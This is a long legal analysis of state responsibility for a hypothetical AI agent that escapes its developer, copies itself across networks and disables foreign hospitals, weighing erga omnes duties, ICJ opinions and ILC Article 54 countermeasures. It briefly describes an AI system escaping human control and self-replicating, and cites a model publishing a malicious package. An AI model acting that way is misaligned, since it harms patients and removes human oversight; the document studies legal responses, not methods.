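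The Chamber answered that a sponsor must use due diligence to make the company comply. In paragraph 180 it considered who could claim compensation for damage to the seabed and the waters above it, where no state is the obvious victim. It said that each party to the Convention "may" be entitled to claim in light of the *erga omnes* character of the duties to preserve that environment, and cited Article 48 of the ILC Articles in support.

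This is very close to H and its AI firm on the facts, but further away on the law. The Chamber gave only an advisory opinion, in cautious words, about damage that had not happened. It also did not need to decide whether the deep seabed is a common good, because the Convention declares it "the common heritage of mankind", and T has no such text for computer networks.

### The climate opinion of 2025

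The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. In paragraph 440 of its opinion of 23 July 2025, the ICJ began with the Commission's remark, in its 2022 commentary, that certain rules on "global common goods" may produce duties to all states. It then found that all states have a common interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". It concluded that states' duties to protect the climate system and other parts of the environment from greenhouse gas emissions are owed to everyone, "in particular the obligation to prevent significant transboundary harm".

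Jackson and Paddeu point out that the Court had never before derived a duty to all states from the idea of a common good. They also find the Court's reasoning incomplete. If only "certain" rules on common goods create such duties, a link to a common good is necessary but not sufficient, and the Court did not explain what else is required. They suggest that the structural test may supply the missing condition, since damage to a common good is unlikely to fall on one state in particular.

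The Court's closing words do not make the duty to prevent cross-border harm, which H may have broken, a duty to all states in every case. T will want to rely on them because they seem to describe it that way without qualification. But the Court was describing the duties that protect the environment from greenhouse gases, of which it singled out the prevention duty as the main one, and it had limited its finding with the phrase "in the present context". If a factory in H poisons a river that flows into A, the claim is still mainly A's. Burning gas to power data centres is the only AI activity that the opinion plainly covers.

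Paragraph 428 of the opinion helps T more. There the Court applied to the climate the familiar rule that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies. H's failure to supervise its firm is the same type of fault.

The individual opinions add little on this point, and none supplies the missing test. Jackson and Paddeu count only two judges who mention it. Dire Tladi, who had led the Commission's work on peremptory norms, wrote about how those norms relate to obligations *erga omnes*. Abdulqawi Yusuf complained that the Court had failed to distinguish between groups of states. He wanted it to consider whether small island states were injured states in their own right, according to the summaries the ICJ (2025) issued with the opinion. The other judges wrote mostly about fossil fuels, development, human rights and rising seas. The Court's opinion was unanimous, so T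 can cite it without having to answer a dissent.

In his declaration, Judge Georg Nolte dates the duty to prevent environmental harm to the 1940s but argues that it could not have applied to greenhouse gases until the second half of the 1980s, when a general understanding of the risk emerged. On that reasoning, an existing duty applies to a new danger only once the danger is widely recognized. T would have to show that the danger from AI is widely recognized, and recent government statements are useful evidence of this.

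### T's argument for a duty to all states

T would first point to shared networks. Hospitals in A, B and T run much of the same open-source software, download updates from the same repositories and find other computers through the same addressing system. No state can secure all of this alone, and one careless host can expose all the others. The malicious package that an Anthropic model published in 2026 ran on outside machines through this kind of sharing. In 2021 a UN working group open to all member states agreed on the need to try to ensure the general availability and integrity of the internet, although it did so in the part of its report on voluntary norms.

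T should quote the Corfu Channel judgment, in which the ICJ held that Albania should have announced the minefield "for the benefit of shipping in general", and not just to the British ships. The court based this duty partly on elementary considerations of humanity and the freedom of maritime communication, neither of which was particular to Britain. T can argue that a state which knows of a self-copying attack program must likewise alert network operators in general. Britain was the only claimant, and no court has relied on the phrase to find a duty owed to all states, but it is the closest support for T in the older case law.

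The structural test also gives T some support. H cannot shut down the original system for A while keeping it running for T, so the duty to shut it down cannot be divided into separate duties to each state, as a duty to warn can when H warns A but not B. While the agent can still copy itself to new machines, nobody knows whose hospital it will hit next, so requiring a victim would leave every state without a claim until the damage was done.

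T can add that hospital patients are dying or in danger, and that the 1970 examples include the basic rights of the human person. This point is weaker than it sounds, because the Court was thinking mainly of how governments treat people in their power. It has not held that a state owes all states a duty to protect patients abroad from a private company's software.

Finally, T can cite what governments said in late 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month. Catherine Thorbecke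 (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, in China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The leaders of Britain and China use nearly the same words, which gives T good evidence that governments see loss of control over AI as a danger to everyone. Nolte's reasoning requires that kind of general recognition.

### H's argument against it

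H's best point is that no court has recognized a duty to all states to contain AI, and no treaty creates one. The Corfu Channel duty protects "the rights of other States", which suggests the claim belongs to the state whose rights were infringed. The cases on cross-border harm follow that pattern. The United States claimed for the damage from the Canadian smelter, and Argentina sued over the pulp mills on its border river.

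Those cases also weaken T's point about structure. The smelter could not stop its fumes from reaching one farm but not the next, so its duty to control them was as indivisible as the duty to switch off an AI system. Yet nobody thought this gave an uninvolved state such as Peru a claim. A measure may benefit many states without being owed to all of them. T must also show that the danger itself is common, which the smelter's was not, because its fumes reached only one valley.

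The comparison with the atmosphere can also be challenged. Nobody owns the global atmosphere, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. The cables and machines of a computer network belong to particular firms and stand in particular countries, and each state can regulate or disconnect those on its territory. If T has installed a security update that A neglected, as it may have, the same agent is a catastrophe for A but only a nuisance for T, whereas no state can protect itself from a warming climate in this way.

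For the treaty duties, the Court could also rely on two climate agreements in which almost every state had accepted that climate change is "a common concern of humankind". No treaty with comparable membership describes AI this way.

H will have little trouble answering the political statements. Burnham called on nations to agree, which implies that they have not done so. China's account of Shenzhen describes what two countries should do and mentions no legal duty to the other 190 or so. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included it. On 19 November Trump had told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns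 against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November 2026). These statements help to show what governments knew about the risk, but they offer very little evidence of *opinio juris* and do not show that governments accepted a duty.

H has the stronger argument under current law, especially when a system has hit two known countries and stopped. Its advantage is smaller when an agent is spreading through networks worldwide and nobody can predict where it will strike, because that danger starts to resemble damage to a commons. T could make the wider argument in good faith, as an extension of the climate opinion, but its lawyer should tell the government that a court would probably reject it.

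The government should also consider that, if T wins, T will owe all states the same duty as H. If T has AI companies of its own, any state could then invoke the rule against T the next time one of their systems escapes from a test.

### Duties to all parties to a treaty

T may be able to avoid most of this argument by relying on a treaty. An obligation *erga omnes partes* is owed to every party to a treaty, so T can rely on it if T and H have both joined. To decide whether a treaty creates such an obligation, the ICJ looks at the treaty's object and purpose. In 1951 it wrote that the parties to a treaty like the Genocide Convention have no interests of their own in it and "merely have, one and all, a common interest". In 2022 it relied on that idea to let The Gambia pursue a case against Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, although the alleged crimes had done The Gambia no particular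 harm.

The method is loose, because a treaty with a common purpose also contains routine provisions. For example, in paragraph 440 of its climate opinion, the ICJ treated the obligations of states under the climate treaties as duties to all parties. In the next paragraph it referred to "some provisions" of such treaties and to the "main mitigation obligations". Jackson and Paddeu cannot tell whether the second paragraph narrows the first or only illustrates it. T should therefore base its claim on a central provision of the treaty rather than a routine one such as a reporting deadline.

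If an AI system helps a firm in H develop a biological weapon, the Biological Weapons Convention is the best candidate for the source of a duty owed collectively to the parties. The parties declare in the preamble that they act for the sake of all mankind, and the duty to prevent development on a state's own territory is central to that aim. No court has ruled that the parties owe this duty to one another collectively, but the argument that they do is strong.

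Human rights treaties protect a common interest too. The UN Human Rights Committee took the view in 2004 that every party to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a legal interest in whether every other party performs its obligations. That would let T object to a breach by H, but it would not solve the problem that the patients are outside H's territory.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime offers less support. Under it, H owes help with an investigation to the state that asks, such as A, and T has no obvious part in that duty. The duty to criminalize hacking looks more collective, but it would not require H to stop the agent.

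Governments could close the gap by turning the Manchester Compact into a treaty that describes loss of human control over AI as a common concern of humankind and states that each party owes its duties of containment to all the others. The ICJ gave weight to "common concern" wording in 2025, and the express statement would leave little room to dispute that the duties are owed to every party. The same words in a political declaration would not have that effect.

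H could also bind itself by a unilateral promise, as France did over its nuclear tests. The ICJ noted that France had made its promise *erga omnes*, so if H's president made a binding public promise to shut down any AI system that escaped human control, T could hold H to it. Few leaders are likely to make such a promise.

### From genocide to lax licensing

The table rates the claim that H owes its duty to all states, assuming T can prove a breach. The hypothetical case involving H falls between the entries on worldwide spread and on hospitals in A and B, because the agent has copied itself abroad but has so far done damage in only two countries.

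| What H does | Does H owe the duty to all states? | Main support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly hosts a system that helps to carry out genocide | Yes, settled | Barcelona Traction; a peremptory norm; the Genocide Convention | Proving what H knew |
| Lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression run by AI | Yes, settled | Barcelona Traction; a peremptory norm | Aggression means armed force by a state, so a private firm's system does not qualify |
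| Lets a firm use AI to develop a biological weapon | Strong claim, among parties to the Convention | The treaty's purpose and its text on prevention | No court has ruled on this treaty |
| Lets an AI system seriously damage the high seas or the atmosphere | Strong claim | The 2011 and 2025 opinions | Both are advisory, and the 2025 finding concerns greenhouse gases |
| Leaves a self-copying system to spread through networks worldwide | Arguable | The climate opinion, by analogy; a danger with no single victim | Networks are not a physical commons, and no court has ruled |
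| Leaves running a system that disables hospitals in A and B | Weak claim | The Corfu Channel phrase on shipping in general; the right to life | A and B are identifiable victims with claims of their own |
| Ignores an intrusion into one foreign database | Very weak claim | Government statements on human control | One victim, limited harm and no common good |
| Licenses AI firms laxly, with no specific danger known | No, on present law | A future treaty might create the duty | H may not have breached anything |

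## Deciding whether the responding state is itself injured

T does not need to resolve the dispute over Article 54 if H has also injured T. Article 49 allows an injured state to take ordinary countermeasures, subject to the usual conditions, whether or not H owes its duty to all states. T's lawyer should therefore first look carefully for an injury to T. T has lost nothing so far, but a state can be legally injured without suffering any loss.

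Under Article 42, a state is injured if the wrongdoer owed the duty to it individually, if the breach of a collective duty specially affects it, or if the breach radically changes the position of every state to which the duty is owed. In the yearbook edition of its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) adds that one wrongful act may injure several states and also give others a claim under Article 48. The injuries to A and B therefore do not determine whether T is also injured.

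### A duty owed to T individually

The simplest case is a treaty between two states, but a state can also owe a duty to one other state at a time under custom or a multilateral treaty. The Commission's examples include the duty to protect an embassy and some rules on shared rivers. The Corfu Channel duty is also of this kind because it protects the rights of particular states. T must show that H let the agent infringe one of T's rights.

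Suppose T's engineers find idle copies of the agent on forty government servers. On the French view of sovereignty, T is injured even though every server still works. If the engineers had to take the tax system offline for three days to remove the copies, T might also meet the stricter test that most Western governments apply. H would reply that the Tallinn Manual requires serious adverse consequences, and would check whether T has ever endorsed the French view.

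Even if T wins that argument, it gains only a limited right to respond, because Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury suffered. T could cite the attacks on A and B as evidence of how grave H's failure was, but it would still struggle to justify freezing $500 million over forty infected servers.

T has a harder case if the scan finds nothing and T merely runs the same hospital software as A. If a state breaches a duty of prevention only when the harm occurs, H has not yet breached that duty toward T. T would do better to base its claim on H's failure to warn. If a court accepted that H had a duty to warn, H would owe it to each exposed state separately and would breach it by staying silent, even if the agent never reached T. T would need evidence that H could have identified T as exposed, such as a list of vulnerable software in the warning that H received.

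### A state that the breach specially affects

This ground applies only to collective duties, so T would first have to establish that H owes its duty to all states or to a group that includes T. T would also have to show that the breach affects it in a way that distinguishes it from the other states. The International Law Commission's example is pollution of the high seas. Every party to the law of the sea convention has an interest in clean oceans, but the injured states are those with toxic residue on their beaches or fisheries that have to close. The Commission set no threshold, and *The Countermeasures of Others* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2024) calls the category "somewhat elusive".

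A and B would qualify easily. T's forty infected servers might distinguish it from other states if the agent had reached four countries, but not if it had reached 150. As the agent spreads, it becomes easier to argue that H's duty is collective but harder for T to distinguish itself. Exposure alone would not distinguish a state either, because every country that runs the software is exposed.

The cost of precautions may count toward whether a state is injured. A fishery that closes because of toxic residue loses money even if nobody eats contaminated fish. If the agent probes the controls of T's main port and T has to shut the port for a week, T's loss looks much the same.

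The United States has stretched the category much further. In late 2023 it circulated a discussion paper among the G7 on seizing the Russian state assets that their governments had frozen after the invasion of Ukraine. Ukrinform's *U.S. says there is legal route to seize Russian assets for Ukraine*, which relays a Financial Times report, quotes the proposal that "G7 members and other specially affected states" seize the assets as a countermeasure. Turan's *G7 moves closer to seizing Russian assets for Ukraine* quotes the legal justification that these states had been "injured as specially affected" by Russia's breach. The argument relied on what Ukraine's allies had spent to support its economy and army. If the argument held, the United States could act under Article 49 and would not need the disputed right of non-injured states to take countermeasures.

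The lack of a threshold helps the American argument, and the sums were large. But the allies chose to spend the money, unlike a coastal state whose beaches are polluted by oil. The war's other economic effects, such as higher grain and fuel prices, reached so many countries that they hardly distinguish the United States. Neighbours that took in millions of refugees have a better claim. The American argument would also mean that any state could become injured by sending aid to the victim, leaving almost no distinction between Articles 42 and 48.

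T should not copy it. Sending $50 million and a team of engineers to help A, an injured state, restore the hospitals does not make T an injured state.

### A breach that changes every party's position

Some treaties work only if everybody complies. In a disarmament treaty, each party gives up its weapons because the others do, so a party that secretly rearms undermines the bargain for all of them. Lawyers call these obligations interdependent, and a serious enough breach injures every other party, whether or not anyone has suffered damage. In another of the Commission's examples, if a party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed sovereignty over an unclaimed area, all the others could demand as injured states that it annul the claim.

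No general treaty limits AI development in this way, but governments could write one. Suppose T, H and forty other states agree to train no AI system above a fixed amount of computing power, and H secretly trains one with ten times that amount. H's breach gives it a lead over the other parties and defeats the purpose of their restraint. Each of them would be injured even if the system had never harmed anyone, and T could suspend H's flights under the ordinary rules.

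Not every breach of such a treaty would have this effect. The Commission wanted the category to stay narrow, so a late annual report from H would not injure the other forty-one parties. A breach would also lack this effect if the treaty only required each party to keep its own systems under human control, because T would still have good reason to control its systems after H had failed to control its own. Human rights treaties are similar, since torture in one country gives no other country a reason to torture. Negotiators who want every party to be able to respond to a breach should therefore state in the treaty that each party accepts the limits on condition that the others observe them.

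The Biological Weapons Convention is the nearest existing candidate. If H's government used AI to build a biological arsenal, every party could argue that its own restraint had become dangerous. The argument would be much weaker if a private firm developed one pathogen and H carelessly failed to notice.

A party injured in this way could also suspend the treaty itself, under the law of treaties. This would be a poor remedy for T, because if T used the suspension to train its own oversized system, the world would have two. As Jackson and Paddeu explain, a countermeasure need not concern the same subject as the breach. T can therefore suspend flights while keeping its own AI limits in place.

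### Doubts about the boundary

The line between interdependent obligations and duties owed to all parties is unclear. Asada points out that the commentary uses nuclear-free zone treaties as an example of both. Some scholars, including Yuji Iwasawa, now the ICJ's president, have suggested that the commentary is mistaken, because Articles 42 and 48 deal with different kinds of obligation. Others reply that a disarmament duty can belong to both categories. In 2000, Crawford classed interdependent obligations as a subcategory of duties owed to all parties, in which a breach hurts each party enough to treat it as individually injured.

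The classification matters because only an injured state has a clear right to countermeasures. Crawford's view best explains the overlapping examples, but T should not rely on it alone. T could claim to be both an injured and a non-injured state, as the Marshall Islands did when it sued nuclear powers for failing to pursue disarmament. The ICJ dismissed those cases in 2016 because it found no dispute between the parties, so it did not decide which description was right.

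### What Article 48 gives a non-injured state

If T fails all these tests, it can still make formal claims under Article 48, provided the duty is a collective one that H owes to T among others. T may demand that H stop the breach and give assurances that it will not happen again. It may also demand reparation, but only for the injured states or the other beneficiaries of the duty. T could therefore call on H to disconnect the original system, hand over the information needed to find the copies, and compensate A and B for their $2 billion in losses.

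T, like any state, may protest without showing a particular interest. The International Law Commission distinguishes a protest from invoking responsibility, which means making a specific claim or filing a lawsuit. To invoke responsibility, T must give H notice of its claim. The notice need not be in writing, but written notice is easier to prove.

Asada lists several questions that Article 48 leaves open. One is what T must do with any compensation it wins, although handing it to A and B seems the obvious answer. Another is whether T may still claim if A has waived its rights. The Commission's commentary gives T some support here, because it says that an injured state may be unable on its own to release the wrongdoer from continuing duties to a wider group. If H paid A to drop the matter and left the agent running, T could argue that it was still entitled to demand a shutdown.

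### From South West Africa to the Rohingya

For a long time, a state in T's position could not expect the ICJ to hear its claim. Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa over its rule of South West Africa, now Namibia, where it had imposed apartheid. In 1966 the Court rejected the claims by its president's casting vote, holding that the two countries had no legal right or interest of their own in the matter. It added that international law did not recognize an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that any member of a community may bring in the public interest.

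The Barcelona Traction judgment suggested a different approach in 1970, but the Court did not clearly apply it to standing, the right to bring a claim, until Belgium sued Senegal over Hissène Habré. Belgium argued that it also had a special interest because some of Habré's accusers were Belgian nationals. In 2012 the Court found no need to decide that point, because any party to the Convention against Torture could bring the claim.

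When The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, Myanmar argued that only a specially affected state could sue, and that Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled, was a more natural claimant. The International Court of Justice rejected the objection in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022). It held that the victims' nationality was irrelevant and that the influx of refugees into Bangladesh did not affect the other parties' right to assert the common interest.

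In its merits judgment of 19 November 2026, the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide (*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, 2026). It ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, to restore or replace their property, and to pay compensation where that was not enough. Myanmar must report within two years on what it has restored and what compensation it proposes.

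In EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig point out that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that, like The Gambia, was not itself injured. The Commission had acknowledged in 2001 that the part of Article 48 allowing such requests went somewhat beyond existing law, and Myanmar told the Court that states had hardly used it. The Court refused, however, to order citizenship for all Rohingya, which it considered beyond the scope of what was appropriate.

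T can now cite a binding judgment that a non-injured state may seek compensation for the victims. But the judgment concerned genocide and a treaty whose parties plainly share an interest in compliance. H's careless supervision of a software firm is a very different case, and T would still have to prove that H owed the duty to all states.

### Judge Xue's objections, and the need for consent

Judge Xue Hanqin dissented on standing in both 2012 and 2022. According to Asada's summary, Xue distinguished a legal interest in compliance from a right to sue, and argued that the Barcelona Traction judgment had not addressed standing. Xue also pointed out that both conventions let a state opt out of the clause that sends disputes to the Court, which would make little sense if every party had a universal right to sue.

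The first distinction is logically sound, but the Court has repeatedly rejected it. Asada thinks the Court had already answered the point about opting out, because standing and jurisdiction are separate requirements. In 2024 Xue accepted that South Africa, another non-injured state, had standing to sue Israel over Gaza.

Jurisdiction will probably be the bigger obstacle for T, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented. In 1995 the Court agreed with Portugal that all states must respect the East Timorese people's right to self-determination, but it declined to rule on Portugal's case against Australia because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented. In 2006 it held that even an allegation of genocide could not give it jurisdiction over Rwanda.

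The Gambia could bring its case under a clause in the Genocide Convention. No such clause covers the Corfu Channel duty, so T would need H's general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, another treaty that covers the dispute, or H's consent to this particular case. Neither the United States nor China currently accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The Biological Weapons Convention provides for complaints to the Security Council but has no clause that lets one party take another to the ICJ.

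### Why a right to sue is not a right to countermeasures

Even if T may demand compliance in court, it does not follow from the ILC Articles that T may enforce compliance by suspending flights. Article 49 allows "an injured State" to take countermeasures, while the claims listed in Article 48 do not include them. The International Law Commission says that an injured state may use every means of redress in the Articles, and it distinguishes such a state from one with only a shared interest.

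The Commission's commentary on Article 42 includes "even the taking of countermeasures" among the formal steps that can count as invoking responsibility. This slightly helps T, which could argue that its entitlement to invoke responsibility under Article 48 must therefore include countermeasures. But the passage explains what invocation means, not who may take each step, and the next paragraph assigns the right to take countermeasures to injured states.

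Suing and taking countermeasures also carry different risks if T is wrong about the facts. If T sues, judges reject the claim and H loses little beyond its legal costs. If T grounds H's airlines, they lose money before anyone independent has looked at the evidence. If T's eleven allies do the same, H faces twelve sets of measures at once, though each may look modest on its own.

Supporters of a wider right to countermeasures argue that courts often lack jurisdiction, so a state that can only sue may have no means of enforcing a duty that supposedly concerns every state. That is a good reason for governments to create such a right, but it does not prove that they have done so. Asada treats standing to sue as largely settled, at least for duties under treaties, yet wants the Commission to leave countermeasures out of its new project because they are so contentious. The Rohingya judgment does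 not establish a right to countermeasures either. The Gambia obtained its remedies from a court, and the ruling would not have excused it for breaching a treaty with Myanmar to get the same result.

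## Reading Article 54 and its drafting history

If T is not an injured state, the only provision on countermeasures left to it is Article 54, which is one sentence long. The International Law Commission intended that sentence neither to permit countermeasures by non-injured states nor to refuse them, though T's lawyer will want to read it as permission and H's lawyer as a refusal. The Commission had drafted an express right for non-injured states in 2000 but withdrew it a year later after governments objected.

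### The text, phrase by phrase

Article 54 begins with "This Chapter does not prejudice the right", referring to the chapter on countermeasures, Articles 49 to 54. Lawyers call this kind of provision a saving clause because it leaves a question open, neither granting nor denying a right. Without Article 54, H could argue that the chapter rules out countermeasures by any other state, since Article 49 mentions only "an injured State".

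The clause covers "any State, entitled under article 48, paragraph 1" to invoke responsibility, so it applies to T only if H broke a duty owed to all states or to a group that includes T. If H owed the duty to A and B alone, Article 54 does not apply to T, even if A asks T for help.

Under Article 54, any measure must be "against that State", meaning the responsible State. Copies of H's agent are running on servers in other countries, but Article 54 does not help T cut off those countries as well unless they too have broken a duty of the same kind.

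Under Article 54, the measure must aim at "cessation of the breach and reparation". Article 48 also lets T demand assurances that H will not repeat the breach, but Article 54 does not mention them. If H disconnected the system and paid A and B in full, T could not rely on Article 54 to keep H's reserves frozen until H passed a law on licensing AI firms.

T must also act for the injured state or for those the broken duty was meant to benefit. Here that means A, B and perhaps the hospital patients. T is not among them, so it could not use the clause to recover money it spent helping A. The reference to beneficiaries matters most when no other state is injured, as when a government massacres its own people.

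The most disputed words in Article 54 are "lawful measures". Articles 49 to 53 all refer to "countermeasures", and the International Law Commission (2001) explained in its commentary that it chose a different term here so as not to prejudice any position on whether countermeasures by non-injured states are lawful. The wording is circular because it lets T take whatever measures the law already allows, so T's lawyer has to look outside the Articles to find out what those are.

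### What the Commission found in 2001

Paragraph 6 of the commentary explains why the Commission went no further. The Commission had reviewed six episodes between 1978 and 1998 in which states acted against a wrongdoer without claiming an injury of their own, and it described the practice as "limited and rather embryonic". It concluded that there appeared to be "no clearly recognised entitlement" to take countermeasures in the collective interest, and left the matter to "the further development of international law".

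T can fairly point out that the Commission did not find that the law prohibited such measures. But T cannot argue that whatever international law does not forbid is allowed, because its air services treaty already forbids it to stop H's flights. T therefore needs an excuse for breaking the treaty, and the Commission did not provide one by leaving the question open.

The International Law Commission observes in paragraph 5 that where one state was the main victim, the others had acted at its request and on its behalf. It compared this with the ICJ's rule on collective self-defence, under which a state may use force to defend another only if the attacked state asks for help. A and B are obvious victims, so T should have a written request from at least one of them before it acts.

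### Nicaragua v. United States

H's best judicial authority is a 1986 ICJ judgment that predates the Articles. The United States had argued that it was helping El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua, which it accused of arming rebels and attacking across borders. The court held that, even if the accusations were true, only the victims could have responded with proportionate countermeasures, and that Nicaragua's acts "could not justify counter-measures taken by a third State".

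Chatham House, a London research institute, describes two ways to read the passage. On one, only the injured state may ever take countermeasures. On the other, the Court rejected these particular measures because the United States had not met the conditions for them. Most of the American measures involved force or the threat of it, which no countermeasure can excuse. But the Court's reasoning cannot rest on force alone, because some of the measures, such as giving the contras money and intelligence, involved neither.

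The judgment is a serious obstacle for T, since the Court's words are general and H will quote them. But it is not a ruling on T's argument, because the Court did not ask in that passage whether Nicaragua had broken a duty owed to all states, which is the only situation that Article 54 concerns. The Commission knew the judgment well and still treated countermeasures by non-injured states as an open question in 2001. Its commentary on Article 54 cites the case only for the rule on self-defence.

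### From state crimes to the draft of 2000

For twenty years the Commission worked with Roberto Ago's idea that some breaches are grave enough to be international crimes of the state itself. In 1996 the Commission adopted a draft that defined these crimes as breaches of obligations essential to the fundamental interests of the international community. The draft treated all other states as injured by such a crime and therefore entitled to take countermeasures, which would have made Article 54 unnecessary.

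According to *Third-party countermeasures* (Dawidowicz 2015), Ago concluded in the 1970s that the organized international community, above all the UN Security Council, should enforce these duties, rather than each government alone.

Many governments disliked the idea of a criminal state, and James Crawford dropped it after taking over the project. He replaced it with the distinction between injured states and states that merely share a legal interest, which remains in Articles 42 and 48. This created the gap that T now faces. A state that would have counted as injured by a crime under the 1996 draft now had only an interest in compliance, and the Commission had to decide what such a state could do.

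Crawford thought non-injured states should be able to respond. He admitted that existing law gave third-state countermeasures no clear support, but he considered the older rules between pairs of states "plainly inadequate" for gross violations of human rights. He also worried that governments without a peaceful means of pressure would turn to worse ones. Another member of the Commission made the same point about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo the year before. Crawford therefore recommended allowing collective countermeasures in response to a "gross and well-attested breach".

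The Commission provisionally accepted draft Article 54 in 2000. It had two limbs:

- **At the injured state's request:** a state with a legal interest in the duty could take countermeasures on behalf of an injured state that asked it to, but only to the extent that the injured state could have taken them itself.
- **After a serious breach:** any state could take countermeasures, without a request, in the interest of the beneficiaries, if the wrongdoer had seriously breached an essential obligation to the international community as a whole.

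A further paragraph required states acting together to cooperate so that they met the ordinary conditions.

Even this draft might not have been enough for T. Under the first limb, A could have asked T to suspend H's flights, but T would still have had to show that H owed it the duty. The second limb was meant for breaches such as genocide. H's 30 days of silence was negligent and did great damage, but few lawyers would put it in the same class as genocide.

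### What governments said

Governments commented on the draft in writing and in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. The table sorts most of their comments from 2000 and 2001.

| Position | Governments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Chile, Costa Rica, France, Italy, the Netherlands, South Africa (for the Southern African Development Community), Spain | Spain called the draft "correct"; Italy suggested that it should go further |
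| Conditional support, or a call for safeguards or more work | Argentina, Australia, Austria, Brazil, Denmark (for the Nordic states), Germany, Indonesia, Jordan, Poland, Russia, Slovenia | Argentina wanted tighter limits than those on injured states; Russia seemed to accept measures only after the gravest breaches |
| Fear of abuse, or a preference for UN control | Algeria, Botswana, Cyprus, Greece, Guatemala, Hungary, Iran, Iraq, Slovakia, South Korea, Tanzania | Tanzania called countermeasures "a threat to small and weak States" |
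| Deletion, or a saving clause instead | China, Cuba, Israel, Japan, Mexico, the United Kingdom, the United States | China argued that only an injured state may take countermeasures; Mexico rejected even a saving clause |

India and Sierra Leone are hard to classify. India wanted countermeasures left out of the Articles altogether, but it also seemed to accept that the law on collective responses was developing.

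The main fear was that powerful states would abuse the right. Botswana expected them to use the draft against weaker states they disliked for other reasons. Germany, which was open to the idea, warned that governments might pass off disproportionate measures as the defence of a common interest. An AI dispute would not always follow this pattern, since the host might be the United States or China, and smaller states would be looking for a lawful response. But a state that large can usually retaliate, so in practice the right would still be easiest to use against weak hosts.

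Israel objected on institutional grounds, fearing "a parallel mechanism for responding to serious breaches" that lacked the coordination and balance of existing ones. Greece wanted states to refrain from acting alone once the Security Council had taken up a matter. Dawidowicz answers that the Council's job is to restore peace rather than enforce the law, and that it has often taken no enforcement action after grave breaches. This answer is convincing for the two countries where most leading AI companies are based, because both can veto any Council measure against themselves.

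Some of the objectors had taken the kind of measures they now opposed. In 1990 the Greek jurist Linos-Alexander Sicilianos attributed this contradiction among Western states to their dislike of the concept of state crimes, which was then tied to the right to take such measures. By 2000 Crawford had removed that concept from the draft, but Britain and the United States still objected to the right.

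### How many governments could have accepted it?

Christian Tams, who wrote a 2005 book on enforcing obligations *erga omnes*, thinks the Commission misread the governments. By Tams's count, more of them accepted than criticized the idea that every state may respond to a serious breach of a duty owed to all, though some accepted it only by implication. Tams concludes that most could have accepted the draft and that Crawford was wrong to give it up.

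On a stricter reading of the same comments, a majority either opposed the draft or feared abuse. The readings differ largely in how the delegations in the second row of the table are counted. If each entry counts once, 18 delegations gave full or conditional support or asked for more work, and 18 feared abuse or wanted the draft removed. If the second-row delegations count as doubters, 7 supported the draft and 29 did not.

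Other counting choices also affect the total. Guatemala complained about countermeasures in general and did not mention third states, so Tams could fairly leave it out. South Africa spoke for a regional group that included Tanzania and Botswana, which each voiced fears of their own. Attributing South Africa's statement to every member of the group would count those two governments on both sides.

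Tams may well be right that the Commission could have saved the draft by adding safeguards, but that would not prove that custom already gave states the right. Several of the more supportive governments treated the provision as new law. The Netherlands called it innovative, Jordan described the concept as new, and Argentina called it progressive development, the Commission's term for proposals that go beyond existing law. Chatham House thinks the objections make it difficult to argue that custom recognized the right in 2001. The stricter reading is the better guide on that point, which is the one that matters to T.

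T's lawyer should also find out what T itself said about the draft article. If T called for its deletion in 2000, T can still change its position, but it should be ready to explain when and why it did so.

### Opposition within the Commission, and the British compromise

The draft also had opponents on the Commission, including Ian Brownlie. Critics called third-state countermeasures a "neologism". They argued that supporters had invented the category after the event, from the selective practice of a few mainly Western states that had rarely described their own measures in that way, and that there was no *opinio juris*. According to Dawidowicz, critics also called the proposal "an invitation to chaos" and a *lex horrenda* (a dreadful law), and predicted that it would eventually extend to the use of force.

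The last prediction was the weakest of these arguments, since Article 50 rules out force in all countermeasures. The complaint about *opinio juris* was much stronger, because the Commission could not claim a legal right for governments that had not claimed it themselves.

Britain, which had warned that the draft could be "potentially highly destabilizing of treaty relations", proposed that the Commission replace the right with a clause that reserved everyone's position. The United States agreed, and Crawford adopted the idea so that a dispute over one provision would not endanger the approval of all the Articles. Dawidowicz attributes the retreat mainly to opposition from a handful of influential states. The final text did not include the express right that its supporters wanted, but it still addressed the subject, which China and Cuba had asked to leave out.

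### Three readings of the final text

On a neutral reading, Article 54 leaves open whether countermeasures by a non-injured state are "lawful measures", which depends on whether custom allows them. The same words could therefore have protected no such countermeasures in 2001 but many later, if custom had changed in the meantime.

T may prefer a permissive reading. Its lawyer could argue that retorsion needs no saving clause, because the Commission placed it outside the Articles. If "lawful measures" meant only retorsion, Article 54 would preserve something that the chapter could not have affected. On this view, the article's position at the end of a chapter on countermeasures shows that the drafters had otherwise unlawful measures in mind and assumed that some of them were justified.

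H can reply that the clause covers only retorsion and measures that some other rule permits, such as a treaty exception. The Commission removed the word "countermeasures" after governments objected to it, and H can argue that T should not be able to put it back by interpretation. The Nicaragua judgment supports H here.

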